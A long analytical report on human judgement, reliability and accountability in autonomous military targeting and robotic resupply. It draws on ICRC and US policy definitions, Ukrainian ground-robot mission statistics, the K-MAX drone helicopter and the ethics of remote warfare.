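# Human judgement and accountability in autonomous targeting and resupply

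## What autonomy means in supply and in targeting

Armed forces use uncrewed machines to carry supplies, watch the enemy and attack. An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with nobody aboard, driven by its own software or by a person at a distance. Drones are the equivalent in the air. Soldiers, manufacturers and journalists call many of these machines autonomous, but they use the word for different things, such as a robot that steers round a shell crater, a program that marks vehicles on a screen, or a missile that picks one ship out of a group.

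Commanders can send a machine into danger in a soldier's place while its operator stays out of the enemy's reach (a standoff operation). They can do this without also letting the machine choose whom to attack, but public debate tends to treat the two decisions as one.

In a hypothetical example, a platoon of thirty soldiers holds a tree line four kilometres from the nearest depot. The road between them is under enemy fire, so a UGV brings the platoon's water, batteries and ammunition. A small unarmed scout drone circles overhead. Software draws a box round each vehicle in the drone's picture and labels it, for example, "military truck" or "civilian car". If the scout drone finds something worth attacking, the platoon leader can call on the crew of a separate attack drone.

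### Who steers and who selects

Under remote control, a person steers the machine or fires its weapon from elsewhere, so the decisions stay with that person. Most uncrewed machines in current wars still work roughly this way. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on a continuous link to an operator, and most become useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Even one small attack drone typically takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide whether to attack.

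*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), does not classify a machine as an autonomous weapon just because software handles its navigation. The platoon's UGV could drive all four kilometres unaided without meeting the paper's definition, even if it carried a machine gun, provided that only a person could aim and fire the gun.

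The labelling software on the scout drone is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person who decides whether to attack. Such systems can do more than draw boxes around objects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that process intelligence, for instance by merging satellite, radar and social-media data, from tools that nominate targets. Both can make the same mistake, but it does more harm in a nomination because an attack may follow directly.

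An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. In the ICRC's description, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, movement, weight or an electromagnetic signal. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The user therefore does not choose or know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, according to the summary page for the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*.

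Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence. Mines are autonomous, and so are the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Mines aside, militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and the ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time.

A machine with a human in the loop attacks nothing until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts as a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop and engages only what an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon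 has a human on the loop. The directive still counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the operator has to be a person, so a second program cannot fill the role.

These categories are hard to separate in practice. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. If his account is right, the same hardware can be a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on the orders for its use.

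Governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have leaned towards defining these weapons by what the hardware can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts who conduct the talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that the word "identify" was among the most debated points in an earlier round, presumably because a definition that requires three functions covers fewer weapons than one that requires two. At the group's final session in 2026, the chair explained that capability determines whether a weapon counts as autonomous, whatever purpose its designers had, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. On that reading, the Altius might well be an autonomous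 weapon however cautiously its owner used it.

Sources disagree on whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous attack drone. Just Security treats the V2U, a Russian drone, as an example, based on Ukrainian intelligence reports. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board and that the V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS also wants the definition to cover command software that assigns targets to many drones at once, since that software selects the targets regardless of what each drone can do. If an army let such software act without approval, that one setting would be the only difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon.

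### The steps of an attack

An attack runs through roughly six steps: find, identify, track, decide, strike, assess. Soldiers call the sequence a kill chain.

When the scout drone searches a road behind the enemy's line, software can fly the search pattern and flag anything warm or moving. A person has already decided where to look and what to look for, and therefore also what nobody will look at.

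The software then identifies the object by giving it a label, perhaps "military truck", often with a score for how well the picture fits. The label gives only the class of object, so a person has to use other evidence to establish who is driving the truck, what it is carrying and whether an army still owns it. If the vehicle is really a farmer's lorry, the label is a false positive, meaning the system has called something a target that is not one. Every later step will be based on that error unless somebody catches it.

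Tracking is mostly mechanical. Software can keep its tracking box on a truck as the truck rounds bends and passes under trees. But if the truck goes into a barn and a truck comes out a few minutes later, the software may carry the old label over, and whoever is watching has to judge whether it is the same vehicle.

Whoever then decides whether to attack must follow three main rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the harm they expect to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take every feasible step to verify the target and spare civilians. The platoon leader must therefore ask what the truck is, who is on the road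 beside it, and whether the attack could wait until the truck has left the village. In the ICRC's reading of the law, machines may perform technical tasks, but people must determine whether the attack is lawful.

For the strike, the crew can fly the attack drone all the way to the truck, or they can lock it onto the truck and let software steer the final stretch. Manufacturers sell this as "last-mile" autonomy, and Ukrainian firms offer it mainly to counter jamming. A person still selects the truck, but nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost. Some last-mile weapons make the final target selection themselves, within limits that operators set beforehand, and so meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

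The last step in targeting is to assess the results of the strike. Software can compare images from before and after and count the destroyed vehicles, but people decide whether to strike again and whether to report that a destroyed truck was carrying bread.

The directive allows a semi-autonomous machine to acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. So the "human in the loop" may perform only one of six steps, using information that a machine has prepared.

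With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes before the target is found. The platoon leader would approve a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon would then find, identify, track and strike whatever fitted. A person has still decided to attack, a point the ICRC insists on against those who speak of the weapon "deciding". The Congressional Research Service reads US policy in a compatible way. On its reading, human judgement over force means involvement in how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. But the platoon leader has less information when deciding, and cannot take into account, for example, a bus that has not yet turned onto the road.

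### The steps of a supply run

The UGV's journey has its own sequence, and people keep a decision at each stage even if software does all the driving.

| Step | What the machine can do | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Estimate needs from past use; check the weight | What the platoon gets and what has to wait |
| Route | Compare paths by distance, slope and known danger | How much risk to accept, and when to leave |
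| Drive | Follow the path, avoid obstacles, stop if the link fails | Whether to take over, wait or turn back |
| Deliver | Stop at the agreed point and send a signal | When soldiers leave cover to unload |
| Return or abandon | Retrace the route, empty or with a casualty aboard | Whether to risk people to recover a stuck vehicle |

Some of these decisions are grave. A platoon leader who sends two soldiers to free a bogged-down UGV exposes them to the danger the vehicle was meant to spare them. But nobody in the sequence chooses a person to attack, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms.

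Supply and targeting can share software, which is one reason people confuse them. The route planner might use the scout drone's labels to keep the UGV away from enemy vehicles. If the drone mislabels the farmer's lorry as a military truck, the UGV takes a longer road, but the same mistake in an attack may kill the farmer.

### Judgement, reliability and accountability

Exercising judgement means weighing the case, which requires time, some information beyond the machine's own output, and the authority to refuse. Pressing "approve" shows little more than that a person was present. One known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead a person to reject it. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents its recommendation can sway people even when the decision is formally theirs alone.

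Reliability is about how often the machine is right and when it fails. A single accuracy figure can be misleading. In an invented example, the scout drone sees 1,000 vehicles in a week, of which 20 are military. The software recognises 18 of those 20 and wrongly marks 5% of the 980 civilian vehicles as military. It labels about 95% of all vehicles correctly, but a "military" label is right only about 27% of the time, because 49 of the 67 vehicles given that label are civilian.

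The conditions in which a weapon is used matter as much as its average reliability. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes software errors, broken communications, human error, decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations. The department adds that minimising failure does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging. The ICRC considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy is trying to deceive them. Claims about training data are little help in judging how a weapon will perform in such conditions. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames, and calculate that this equals just over nine hours of film at cinema speed. They grant that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since engineers probably chose the frames carefully. A buyer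 would want to know which vehicles, seasons and kinds of camouflage the frames cover.

Accountability is about who must explain what happened, and whom a court or an army can punish or order to pay. These may be different parties. For example, an operator may have to explain, a commander may face discipline and a state may compensate the family, but the machine is never accountable. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva experts, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. It is harder to say whether there is always a suitable person to hold accountable. Just Security imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it hunts them individually. If an attack then breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander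 who approved the original target is accountable for it. Such cases raise the worry that philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which, they argue, nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because no person controlled or foresaw what the machine did.

A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes under every heavy vehicle is very reliable in an engineer's sense, but it will also explode under a school bus. A careful drone pilot with a poor camera exercises full judgement but may still hit the wrong truck. If the platoon leader approves every label from excellent software without looking, reliability is high but there is almost no judgement, and accountability appears sound because the approval has a name on it. The UGV that keeps getting stuck is unreliable, but everyone knows who is accountable for it.

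Wood and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that decision support that nominates targets threatens human judgement most, because people can hand over the weighty part of the decision, whereas last-mile autonomy mainly raises worries about reliability. This seems right as a first approximation, but it understates the problem that once a last-mile drone is beyond recall, the operator cannot reconsider.

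### What each kind of evidence can show

Field records, such as a unit's log of supply runs, can show how many loads arrived and how many vehicles the enemy destroyed. They are valuable because they come from real war, but the armies and manufacturers that publish them have reasons to favour months with good results. Tests and audits of labelling software measure error rates under known conditions, and those rates may not hold when the weather changes or a clever enemy tries to fool the software.

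The best evidence about human judgement comes from experiments in which researchers give machine advice to some people but not others, then compare their decisions. These experiments can isolate the effect of the advice, but laboratory volunteers know that nobody will die. Case reports cover actual attacks, where the stakes are real. A good report can establish that a particular failure happened and trace it step by step, but it cannot show how often such failures occur. Outsiders also often lack crucial details. The news outlet Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

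Questions of accountability depend more on argument and texts. Ethical arguments start from premises such as a commander's duty to protect soldiers, and a reader who rejects the premise can reject the conclusion. Legal analysis identifies who owes which duty, though lawyers often disagree. Official rules show what a government has told its forces to do, but they are weak evidence of what an operator does with forty seconds and a label on a screen.

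## Field records of robot resupply

A supply robot's value depends first on how dangerous the same trip is for people. In *Sustain the Mission Project*, a study for the US Army Environmental Policy Institute, Eady, Siegel and colleagues (2009) estimated that danger using fuel and water convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan. They wanted to show how many casualties the army could avoid by burning less fuel, but their figures apply equally to any proposal to take people off the road.

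### Casualties per convoy

The researchers calculated casualty rates by dividing casualties by convoys. An army office that collects lessons from operations reported that 263 soldiers and civilians were killed or wounded on resupply convoys in Iraq in the 2007 fiscal year, and 75 in Afghanistan. The researchers attributed half of these casualties to fuel and a fifth to water, since those were the average shares of a convoy's load by volume. The army did not report how many convoys it ran, so they worked out how many it would have needed. It bought about 87.7 million gallons of fuel for Afghanistan that year, and a typical convoy of 16 supply trucks could carry 97,818 gallons, so it would have needed 897 convoys. Dividing the 38 casualties attributed to fuel by 897 gives 0.042 casualties per convoy, or one for every 24 fuel convoys. The rate for fuel in Iraq was lower, at 0.026.

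The army could therefore expect about 4.2 people killed or wounded for every 100 fuel convoys in Afghanistan. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), a summary of work by the American research organisation RAND, gives a way to estimate how many of those casualties automation might avoid. RAND calculated how many fewer soldiers each of three convoy designs would put at risk than current practice. If casualties fall in the same proportion, the reductions are as follows.

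| Convoy design | Fewer soldiers at risk | Casualties avoided per 100 fuel convoys, Afghanistan | Casualties avoided per 100 fuel convoys, Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following trucks drive themselves, with a soldier in each driver's seat to monitor | 28% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Soldiers in the lead truck, nobody in the trucks behind | 37% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Nobody in any truck | 78% | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Some soldiers remain at risk even in the last design, presumably as escorts. Casualties might not fall in proportion, because attackers could aim at the trucks that still have people in them. RAND worried that a driverless truck might stop at an obstacle it could not handle and hold up the whole convoy, so it recommended starting with a soldier in every driver's seat. The technology for a fully driverless convoy did not exist in 2020.

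The casualty rate is given to three decimal places but is less certain than that. Eady and colleagues assumed full trucks, so if real convoys ran half full, there were twice as many of them and each was half as dangerous. They also assumed that convoys in Afghanistan followed the same pattern as those in Iraq. In April 2013 Katherine Hammack, an assistant secretary of the army, said that one in every 46 convoys in Afghanistan was suffering a casualty, according to *Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013). She put resupply's share of casualties there at 20%. Eady and colleagues put it at 10–12% of all army casualties, while the U.S. Army's *Autonomous transportation* repeats a Pentagon official's figure of 52%. These figures probably differ so much because the sources counted different things, and the highest appears to include road accidents as well as attacks.

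### The K-MAX helicopter

In December 2011 the US Marines began supplying outposts in Afghanistan by air with the K-MAX, a commercial heavy-lift helicopter converted to fly without a pilot. NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, an account from the US Navy's aviation command, reports that two of them had flown 485 sorties by May 2012, all at night, carrying up to 4,500 pounds (about two tonnes) each time. The officer in charge said that the aircraft were fully fit for missions 90% of the time. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2014), later reported a total of more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo over nearly three years. These totals show that supplies arrived, but not how many road convoys the flights replaced.

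On 5 June 2013 a K-MAX crashed while bringing food to an outpost. *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) describes how the remote crew expected a headwind but got a tailwind, which set the 2,000-pound load swinging beneath the aircraft. Investigators found that the crew had intervened too late, and that people near the landing zone should have sent a new weather report and a warning that the helicopter was out of control. A Marine spokesman had said that the aircraft was delivering its cargo without a pilot's input, as KPBS reported in *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013), and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, in a 2013 post with the same title, took this to rule out pilot error. But even in "autonomous mode", the operators still had to notice from another base that something was going wrong.

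### Ukraine's monthly count

Ukraine uses UGVs for resupply on a much larger scale. Russian drones now watch and attack the roads for many kilometres behind the front. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) describes how supplies make the last part of the journey in smaller and smaller vehicles and finally on soldiers' backs. UGVs take over where the risk to crewed vehicles becomes too high.

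Ukrainian units logged 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026. The count then rose every month, reaching 11,028 in April, 19,935 in July, 28,491 in September and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The ten months total about 171,000.

Much of the early growth came from new participants. The number of units using UGVs rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to Bidochko, and *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives 167 for March. Units therefore averaged about 64 missions each in January, 54 in March and 61 in May, so the average unit was no busier in May than in January. Some of the newcomers may also have been running UGVs for months before they started to log them, because the ministry's system for recording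 these missions was new. The ministry's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems* reports that 82 units joined the system within two weeks in December.

A UGV typically carries 200 to 300 kg, according to the ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026). In *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* (2026), James, an American company commander, calculated that 600 pounds (about 270 kg) would supply a company of airborne infantry with roughly a day's food or half a day's water. One of the American fuel convoys carried as much weight as about a thousand UGV loads, so the American casualty rate per convoy should not be applied to each Ukrainian mission. Doing so would credit UGVs with more than 1,300 avoided casualties in October alone. Soldiers on foot are a better comparison. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, equates 200 tonnes of supplies with 10,000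 soldiers carrying 20 kg each, so a 300 kg load replaces about fifteen such trips.

Some units now depend on UGVs for most of their supplies. Bidochko reports that the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment uses them for up to 90% of its deliveries, and a colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute put the figure for the 3rd Assault Brigade's frontline logistics at 70%. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, drawing on interviews by the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, cites a commander who said UGVs handled up to 80% of logistics in the summer. He said the share then fell to about 50% because the weather worsened and machines were in short supply, but not how much each contributed. A position needs about as much food and ammunition in November as in July, so when the UGVs' share drops, soldiers or aerial drones have to carry the difference or the position goes short.

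Tonnage would be a useful check on the mission count, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. In UNN's *In October, our aerial unmanned systems hit 77,000 enemy targets* (2025), Ukraine's commander-in-chief says UGVs delivered almost 300 tonnes of provisions for the whole army in October 2025. The 3rd Assault Brigade reported 300 tonnes of its own robotic deliveries in one month in early 2026. Either that brigade made a disproportionate share of the country's deliveries or the two totals include different things.

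### Failed runs, losses and lives

Units have a material reason to log missions. They record each successful one in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield-management software, and earn "e-points" to spend on equipment in the online marketplace Brave1, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Evacuating one wounded person earns 70 to 120 points, depending on difficulty. By August 2026 units had used the scheme to order nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of UGVs, according to the ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

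The scheme has the merit of sending machines to the units that use them. UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more* reports that specialists from Brave1 check the entries. This should catch invented runs, but it cannot show how many attempts failed, because a UGV that burns halfway to the trench earns no points and does not appear in the total. The ministry says only that the software calculates points from "predefined parameters". Depending on what those are, a unit might also gain by splitting one load into two trips.

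Loss figures come from units and manufacturers, and they vary widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade said in *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that his company had lost two UGVs in its last 60 missions, one to a drone and one to operator error. Operators in the Azov Brigade told Militarnyi that they lose more than ten a month while delivering 20 to 25 tonnes. At 250 kg a load, that is about one UGV lost for every eight to ten runs. The head of the manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five a day. An officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions UGVs fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

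These rates imply very different numbers of attempts in October. If one run in thirty failed, 31,398 successes would mean about 32,500 attempts, compared with about 157,000 if four in five failed. The higher number is hard to believe for the whole country. By August the ministry had contracted just over 22,000 UGVs for the year, far too few to replace losses on that scale unless most UGVs returned undamaged from failed runs. The officer was probably describing the worst stretches of the front. The true national rate could still lie almost anywhere between these extremes, and a commander deciding how many UGVs to send needs the failure rate more than the monthly total.

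Claims about lives saved are weaker still. The ministry writes that each mission represents soldiers' lives "potentially saved", which is fair only in the sense that someone might otherwise have made the trip. The Azov operators equate the ten or so UGVs wrecked each month with dozens of saved lives. That assumes people would have travelled the same routes in the same numbers and that each strike would have killed several of them.

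The most precise figure in circulation is a reduction of up to 30% in personnel losses. Bidochko traces it to a 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model, which predates most of the missions described here. She does not explain the model's method, and the figure is a forecast, so it remains unproven. It is also easy to confuse with a claim by Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, reported by the Lowy Institute, that UGVs could cut the number of infantry needed at the front by up to 30% by the end of 2026. Biletskyi's claim is about troop requirements, and a unit that needs fewer soldiers could still lose the same proportion of them.

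A proper estimate would compare casualties on supply runs before and after a unit received UGVs, or between similar units with and without them. The ministry's monthly totals contain no such comparison. Still, on a road where drones attack most things that move, replacing a driver with an empty vehicle must spare some people, which matters a great deal to commanders with a duty to protect them. It is unclear how many people UGVs spare, and how many of these runs anyone would have attempted on foot.

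Leaders may also use some of the benefit to take new risks. James cites as an advantage of UGVs that leaders could commit smaller teams farther forward, confident of resupplying them. Those teams would be in more danger and would depend on machines whose share of a brigade's supplies fell from 80% in summer to 50% a few months later.

### How much the machines drive themselves

Remote operators drive the vehicles on most of these missions. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most machines called autonomous follow a preset path or steer around simple obstacles. Each additional drone still generally needs another operator.

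The best-documented exception is a run by the 21st Regiment, known as "Lava", which sent a UGV along a 20-kilometre supply route in autumn 2026. According to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, soldiers first used another UGV to scan the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and built a three-dimensional model from the scan. The supply vehicle then navigated by this model while its cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles. An operator could change the route and set the speed for each section, and took over driving for 1.4 kilometres.

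Later reports left out the 1.4 kilometres where the operator stepped in. By November, UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reported that the machine had covered nearly 20 kilometres "without operator intervention", and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* likewise reported a journey without human intervention. The regiment's earlier account is more believable because it is more specific and less flattering. The 1.4 kilometres may well have been the hardest part of the route, although the regiment did not say why the operator stepped in. The preliminary scan also matters because another UGV had to survive the same road first.

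The vehicle drove itself 18.6 kilometres under combat conditions, which is a real achievement, but it did not select anyone to attack, so the name "first combat mission" is misleading. The national statistics are also labelled inconsistently. The ministry's March statement describes that month's missions as "combat and logistical", while its later statements list the same number as logistics and evacuation.

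### What is left for the operator to decide

Driving a UGV remotely is slow, tiring work. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone, and UGVs typically travel at 15 kilometres an hour or less. One unit told the Lowy Institute that a single UGV made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, almost five hours per sortie. Operators can also be close to danger. UNIAN describes one who directs missions from a basement less than ten kilometres from the front.

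Self-driving would relieve some of this strain. The Lava soldiers say it lets operators concentrate on mines and ambushes. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's UGV battalion, told Censor.NET that the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher, and that the goal is one dispatcher for several vehicles. That would be a large gain for an army short of people. But the K-MAX crew in 2013 were dispatchers in much the same sense, and they reacted too late with only one aircraft to watch. An operator with five UGVs would have to notice which one was in trouble and work out what had happened before intervening.

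Decisions about resupply are harder when the link to the UGV is lost. Units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, aerial relays and the satellite internet service Starlink, and since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment that jams the satellite frequencies. When the video cuts out, the UGV may have struck a mine, tipped into a crater or simply stopped on an open road, and the operator may not know which. Somebody then has to choose between waiting, sending another UGV and sending people. Third Army officers told Bidochko that UGVs let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent instead of waiting for approval from above. The choice may therefore fall to someone quite junior, who can see the live video when the link is working.

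If the UGV is carrying only supplies, the officer can usually abandon it. James gives a price of roughly $8,000 to $20,000 for one Ukrainian model and recommends treating such machines as expendable. It is harder to work out what the soldiers waiting for the supplies will do without them.

The decision to send a UGV changes when it will carry a wounded soldier. Small Wars Journal describes the danger that the vehicle could lose its signal or break down, leaving the casualty exposed to drones. Nobody is aboard to drag the casualty into cover or tighten a tourniquet, and a rescue party would face the risk that the UGV was meant to remove. Operators who spoke to Militarnyi called evacuation by UGV "a dangerous adventure". An Azov operator said his unit uses UGVs to evacuate the dead but avoids carrying the wounded on them. A platoon commander quoted by UNIAN said wounded soldiers do not always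 agree to be evacuated this way.

Other units use UGVs to evacuate casualties because they have concluded that the alternative is worse. Ukraine's chief military surgeon told Small Wars Journal that evacuating the wounded from the battlefield in armoured vehicles had become practically impossible. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it now uses UGVs for all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a UGV travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours to fetch a casualty from a route that commanders considered too dangerous for an ordinary vehicle. A drone hit the UGV and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Another soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed the first six UGVs sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive.

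Six failures are easier to persist through when none of them kills a rescuer, and this may be the clearest benefit in the whole record. But the case also shows the risk an operator might be asking a passenger to take. The six vehicles were lost on missions to collect him, and if one had picked him up before it was destroyed, he could have died on it. For a wounded soldier who could hold on in a shelter, the right choice depends on whether he is more likely to survive the ride or the wait. A count of successful evacuations is not enough to calculate his chance of surviving the ride.

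Even the frequency of these evacuations is uncertain. In the two weeks of December when recording began, the ministry verified about 60 evacuations and 4,300 supply missions, but its monthly totals for 2026 combine the two. UA.News, citing soldiers of the Lava regiment through another outlet, puts UGVs' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. That is hard to reconcile with a large brigade moving all its casualties by UGV, unless very few other units do so or the percentage includes journeys far behind the front.

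### Putting guns on supply vehicles

A vehicle that can carry 250 kg of water can also carry a machine gun. When the Marines returned from the first K-MAX deployment in 2012, the detachment's officer in charge recommended a standard aircraft with interchangeable equipment, including missiles or rockets for strike missions. Ukraine's points scheme also links resupply to attack. Units earn the same kind of points for supply runs as for drone strikes, and can spend points earned by delivering food on attack drones.

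Combat still accounts for only 2% of UGV tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, while about 95% involve logistics or evacuation. But the combat uses have grown more ambitious. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s expanding robot army can help address manpower shortages* (2025), the brigade claimed in July 2025 to have seized a Russian position using only robotic systems. Later that year, Ukrainian officers reported that a UGV with a machine gun had held a frontline position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. According to Kirichenko's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), the UGV was under remote control and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. People therefore controlled the gun throughout and had to service the UGV more than twenty times.

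In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried an armed UGV to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-occupied strip of coast, where the UGV drove ashore and engaged targets. Ukrainian special forces had raided the spit in person two years earlier. Bidochko describes the weapon as a remotely operated machine gun with an "AI-assisted targeting system". That phrase could mean either decision support or an autonomous weapon, but the words "remotely operated" suggest decision support, as does general industry practice. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, sells a detection system for armed UGVs that helps an operator spot enemy soldiers at longer range.

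The landing was a standoff operation, since no Ukrainian soldier had to cross the water, and on the available evidence, no machine chose whom to attack. But the problems that push supply UGVs towards self-driving are worse for armed ones. Bidochko reports that even without jamming, Starlink often cannot carry the continuous video that combat UGVs need, and that assaults require both stronger communications and greater autonomy. The Lava regiment plans to extend its self-driving technology to combat tasks. If a supply UGV loses its link, it can stop or continue along a known road, and at worst the army loses the vehicle and its load. An armed UGV that loses its link is useless in a fight unless its software can fire without human approval, so better Russian jamming gives Ukrainian commanders more reason to allow this.

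## Arguments for keeping soldiers at a distance

Most people accept that a machine should carry water up a road under fire if it can do the job as well as a soldier. Defenders of armed drones use the same reasoning, and so do some defenders of weapons that select their own targets, though the argument is weaker there. Philosophers developed most of this reasoning in response to the drones that American crews flew over Afghanistan and Pakistan at very little physical risk to themselves, in some cases from a base outside Las Vegas.

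### The principle of unnecessary risk

The best-known version comes from Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in *Moral Predators* (2010). Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes its central rule, which Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. The argument has four steps:

1. A commander orders a soldier to pursue a good goal.
2. Other things being equal, the commander must choose a means that is just, does not make the world worse, and does not expose the soldier to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.
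3. An uncrewed aircraft removes the risk to the pilot and leaves the pilot as able to act justly as before.
4. So the commander must use the uncrewed aircraft.

Few people would reject step 2. A commander who has a bomb-disposal robot available but sends a corporal to cut the wires by hand has wronged the corporal, even if the corporal survives.

People can disagree about the principle's conditions. Step 1 assumes a justified mission. Strawser wrote in a 2012 newspaper article, excerpted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, that armies should use drones "only for morally justified missions, in pursuit of a just cause". An army fighting an unjust war therefore cannot use the principle to defend its strikes, however safe its pilots are.

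Step 3 is a factual claim that can be false, so the duty depends on evidence about the particular machine and war. If soldiers on foot would recognise a civilian whom the drone's camera would miss, or if the machine often fails to do the job at all, the soldiers' risk has a purpose and the principle no longer rules it out. According to *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), a post on a history blog, Strawser himself concedes that armies should give up drones if studies prove that they make it harder to win over local people.

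The principle forbids risk that achieves nothing, but it does not specify how much extra danger to civilians a commander may accept in exchange for a large reduction in danger to soldiers.

### An operator who can wait

Strawser's other main argument is that distance can also protect the people under the drone. A soldier who hesitates in front of a possible enemy may be killed, while a remote operator risks losing an aircraft. Strawser argues that pilots in no personal danger feel less temptation to break the rules and can evaluate a target before firing. He adds that a team of officers and lawyers could oversee each lethal decision, since the aircraft can record everything. Olsthoorn notes that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, and that its operators may be less prone to frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge.

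The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* describes how an American crew flying a Reaper, a large armed drone, tracked a senior terrorist facilitator in north-east Afghanistan in early 2015. He was walking with a boy, apparently his son. The crew waited until the man walked on alone, then killed him without harming anyone else. Infantry who met the same man on a path might have had seconds to decide. The article presents this single strike as an example of good conduct, so it is evidence that crews can wait, but not of how often they do.

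How long a crew can wait also depends on the aircraft. A Reaper can circle for many hours, but a small attack drone runs on a battery. If the platoon's attack drone has twenty minutes of power left and the truck is about to disappear into a barn, the drone's crew is under pressure again, though nobody is shooting at them. The pressure may be greater if the truck is bringing ammunition to the guns shelling the platoon.

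### Kahn's paradox

Some critics object to the operator's safety itself. In 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn described the "paradox of riskless warfare". States naturally try to protect their own soldiers, but Kahn argued that the better a state succeeds at this, the weaker its justification for killing enemy soldiers. *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (Simpson, 2015) sets out the paradox and then criticises it.

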